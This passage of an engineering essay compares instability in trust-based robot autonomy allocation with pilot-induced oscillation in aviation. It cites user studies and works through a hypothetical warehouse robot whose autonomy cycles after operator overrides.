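Panagopoulos and colleagues also tested that switcher in a simulator, where 13 operators had to explore areas and look for points of interest. The experimenters counted about ten conflicts per trial, so the use of a simulator does not by itself explain the missed warning. The freedom of the task is a likelier cause of the conflicts than the physical robot, though the two simulator studies also differed in other ways.

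The committee said engineers should not accept "A pilot would never do that" as a reason to leave a set of commands out of a test. The search experiment offers a close parallel. Chiou and colleagues placed every sign and victim where operators could see them from the centre of the room, and restricted the operators to visiting that point. Some drove closer anyway, for instance to see the letters on a sign in better light.

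The National Research Council committee recommended that aircraft tests include autopilot disconnections in extreme turbulence, last-moment runway changes and disagreements between crew members, as well as flights in which pilots actively look for problems. A robot trial could similarly include an unexpected handover, a burst of overrides for a reason the robot cannot detect, and several operators who have never used the system.

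### Recover by freezing or slowing the allocator

A pilot can often stop an oscillation by releasing the stick, which reduces the pilot's gain to zero. The counterpart in trust-based autonomy is to freeze the robot's autonomy so that the operator's actions no longer change it. Unlike releasing the stick, this has the advantage of letting the operator keep working.

Panagopoulos and colleagues tested something like a selective freeze. Their switcher estimated where the operator was heading and left the operator in control during exploration. It also used a webcam to judge from the operator's head position whether they were paying attention to the screen. The table compares its per-trial averages with those of the earlier switcher.

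| | Earlier switcher | With intent and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Changes of control | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s |

The differences in conflicts, changes of control and collisions were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. With the new switcher, ten of the 13 operators had no collisions, compared with five before. This is the best evidence for the lesson, but the study added the intent and attention rules together, so their separate effects are unknown.

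However, freezing a robot's level of autonomy to stop the loop is useful only if somebody also chooses a suitable level. On the F-15, a bad response remained in a mathematical model after engineers froze the adaptive network's weights. Similarly, a competent robot frozen while trust is low might remain at a low level of autonomy.

### Expect a suppressor to have side effects

Devices that suppressed oscillations in aircraft sometimes weakened a manoeuvre the pilot needed. On the X-62, Singletary and colleagues accepted some bobbing because reducing it would have taken authority from the pilot. A slower allocator has a similar drawback if the robot needs to change its autonomy quickly.

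Panagopoulos and colleagues tried to limit that drawback by ranking their rules. If the operator was inattentive while driving a moving robot, the switcher took control even if the operator seemed to be exploring. They found no increase in workload or completion time, and so no sign that holding the switcher back caused harm. However, the study was not designed to detect rare cases in which the operator needed help but the exploration rule prevented the switcher from taking control.

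Panagopoulos and colleagues also describe a scheme by Owan and others in which control changes only if the other party consents. This would prevent forced takeovers, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for letting a robot take control. Chiou and colleagues point out that a robot's ability to switch control is valuable when communication fails or the operator is incapacitated. In either case, the operator cannot give the consent this scheme requires.

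### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from aviation is that trust changes over minutes or even several sessions rather than seconds. An operator has time to think, ask a colleague or switch the allocator off, so aviation's advice on recovery is less urgent. The stability calculation still applies, because it depends on the delay relative to the time constant of trust. But a slow cycle is harder to detect. An operator may not connect a cautious robot in the afternoon with a few overrides in the morning, and if trust changes mainly between sessions, a week of daily work may contain only one cycle.

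A pilot doing a task that demands precise control moves the stick continuously, whereas a robot's operator usually makes separate decisions, such as whether to override. Most of the familiar stability measures therefore don't carry over to the operator. Phase margin, for example, has little meaning for someone who acts twice an hour. A more useful margin may be the gap between the condition under which the operator hands over control and the condition under which they take it back.

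Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive such conditions. In a simplified form with single numbers, a person should override the machine when the expected saving is at least

H/p

where H is the cost of taking over, such as the effort of shifting attention, and p is the probability that the person actually exercises the override. If H is 1 and p is 0.5, the saving has to be at least 2. In the other direction, control should return to the machine only when the saving covers the switching costs of both parties. Small changes in who is performing better therefore leave control where it is, which should prevent rapid switching.

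The need to infer trust weakens the comparison more, because an operator's behavior may have another explanation. The operator who drove up to a hazard sign may not have lost confidence in the robot. Li and Zhang's model allows for habit, since people who have just sent a robot a command may be more likely to send another. Asking people about their trust is more direct, but Williams and colleagues note that frequent questions can disrupt the work. A wrong inference can also make the allocator adjust in the wrong direction, which is worse than adjusting too much.

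Designers could avoid part of this problem by studying what they can count. They can use a log to measure how overrides affect autonomy and how autonomy affects later overrides, without knowing what the operator felt. This would be enough to detect a cycle, but not to tell whether trust caused it.

Aviation also has decades of experiments on how pilots track an error, with results that agree closely enough to predict margins. Research on trust has no comparable evidence, so it cannot yet support reliable numerical predictions. Williams and colleagues fitted their model to 51 people doing one simulated search. Banik and Hovakimyan use an override probability that is influenced by trust and workload, but they do not model either, and they left calibration with real operators to future work. Chiou and colleagues' questionnaire did not separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions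 to switch, so after their experiment they wanted a validated way to measure trust before using it to control switching.

The practical lessons suffer less from the lack of validated models. The National Research Council committee found that no organisation, whether it used formal criteria or rules of thumb, had consistently produced aircraft free of unwanted coupling. Aviation's advice to assume a problem exists until tests show otherwise was partly a response to incomplete models.

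Finally, operators can reason about the allocator. An operator who learns that overrides reduce a robot's autonomy might override it to gain control, or hold back to avoid extra requests for help. Pilots also adapt to their machines, but a pilot in a landing flare has little to gain by deceiving the control system. Banik and Hovakimyan assume that person and machine share one objective, which leaves out this kind of gaming. Gaming could be the most serious difference from aviation in workplaces where operators have delivery quotas or take the blame for the robot's mistakes. The same reasoning might also help, since an operator who recognises a cycle can stop contributing to it.

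### Could the precedent lead to the wrong repair?

The search robot already had some smoothing and a pause between switches, but the conflict persisted. An engineer thinking of pilot-induced oscillation might add more of both. In the later study, however, the improvement came with information about what the operator was doing. On this view, the robot had misinterpreted the operator's actions, and a theory of gain and lag was a distraction from that problem.

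The objection is stronger for trust, because nobody has shown that trust-based allocation oscillates. A more plausible danger may be that low trust and low autonomy reinforce each other, which can happen without any delay in the loop. A designer who guarded against oscillation by making every adjustment small could leave a capable robot underused for longer.

Misread situations also occur in aviation. The Boeing 777's control law stayed in its in-air form after the main wheels were on the runway, and engineers improved control by changing the law at touchdown. Better information about the situation was part of the fix there too. On the robot, the exploration rule stopped an operator's detour from triggering a takeover, which removed the operator's reason to take control back. The same software change can be described as understanding the operator better or as reducing the loop's gain to zero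 for one kind of input.

This reply is convincing for conflicts over control, where the logs show each party responding to the other. It does not justify using a pilot's stability margins to predict trust. Aviation is a sound guide to what engineers should test, if they look for slow drift as well as oscillation.

### A warehouse robot that backs off after each override

A hypothetical warehouse robot treats every override as a sign of lost trust. Its autonomy runs from 0, where it checks each route with the operator, to 100, where it chooses all its own routes. It does the driving at every level, so the operator always has something to override.

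The robot adjusts its autonomy every ten minutes. It subtracts 20 points for each override in that period, then adds 20 so that its autonomy can recover. The operator reacts to how much the robot did in the previous period, with no overrides if autonomy was 50 or less and one for every 10 points above that. If L is the level of autonomy and N is the number of overrides, then

next L = L − 20N + 20

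N = (previous L − 50)/10, or 0 if that is negative

and L cannot go below 0 or above 100. At 60 there is one override per period, the two adjustments cancel, and autonomy stays where it is.

One day a spill closes an aisle. The operator knows about the spill but the robot has no information about it, so the operator overrides the robot three extra times in one period. The table shows the results for steps of 20 points and 5 points, rounded to whole points.

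| Ten-minute period | Autonomy, steps of 20 | Autonomy, steps of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the spill) | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 45 |
| 3 | 0 | 45 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 | 55 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 80 | 63 |
| 8 | 80 | 63 |
| 9 | 40 | 61 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 |

With steps of 20, the robot's autonomy level keeps cycling between 0 and 80 every 70 minutes, long after somebody has cleared up the spill. When the level is low, the operator stops overriding the robot and the level climbs. By the time the operator reacts, it has climbed too far. A half-hour trial that began with the spill would miss the cycle and show only a robot becoming more cautious after several complaints.

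With steps of 5 points, the robot returns to about 60 with a slight overshoot. In this model, small swings die out if the step is below 10 points. If the operator reacted within the same period instead of the next, the limit would be 20 points.

The operator could also have a button to mark an override as "blocked aisle", and the allocator would ignore overrides marked this way. Autonomy would stay at 60 throughout the spill. This copies the idea of using the operator's intent, but it leaves the unstable rule in place. With steps of 20, one extra override for any other reason would start the same cycle, so the robot needs smaller steps as well.

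Telling the operator that autonomy has fallen to 0 would not change these numbers unless the operator acted on it. An explanation, such as "lowered after four overrides", would at least let the operator see the mistake and restore the earlier level.

If a supervisor notices the cycle and freezes the allocator, the result depends on when they do it. Freezing it in period 8 would hold autonomy at 80 and bring three overrides in every later period, while freezing it in period 10 would leave the operator checking every route. The supervisor should set the level to 60 before freezing it.

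The lower limit can also add a delay. Suppose the spill had caused five extra overrides, and the software kept an internal score that could fall below 0. The score would drop to −40, and autonomy would start to rise 20 minutes later than if the score had stopped at 0. Aircraft engineers call this integrator windup, and the committee's remedy is to limit the internal value too.

Smaller steps delay the loss of autonomy when the robot develops a real fault. Suppose a damaged sensor causes four overrides in every ten-minute period. Autonomy falls from 60 to 0 in one period with steps of 20, but takes 40 minutes with steps of 5, because it falls by 15 points per period. The designer can reduce the harm by making every override stop the robot at once and by adding a separate rule for dangerous faults, while the general level of autonomy changes slowly.

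An operator who dislikes checking routes could also misuse the "blocked aisle" button by pressing it after every override. The allocator would then count no overrides, and autonomy would climb to 100 however badly the robot drove. A trial with cooperative volunteers might never reveal this, so some test operators should know the rule and have a reason to exploit it.
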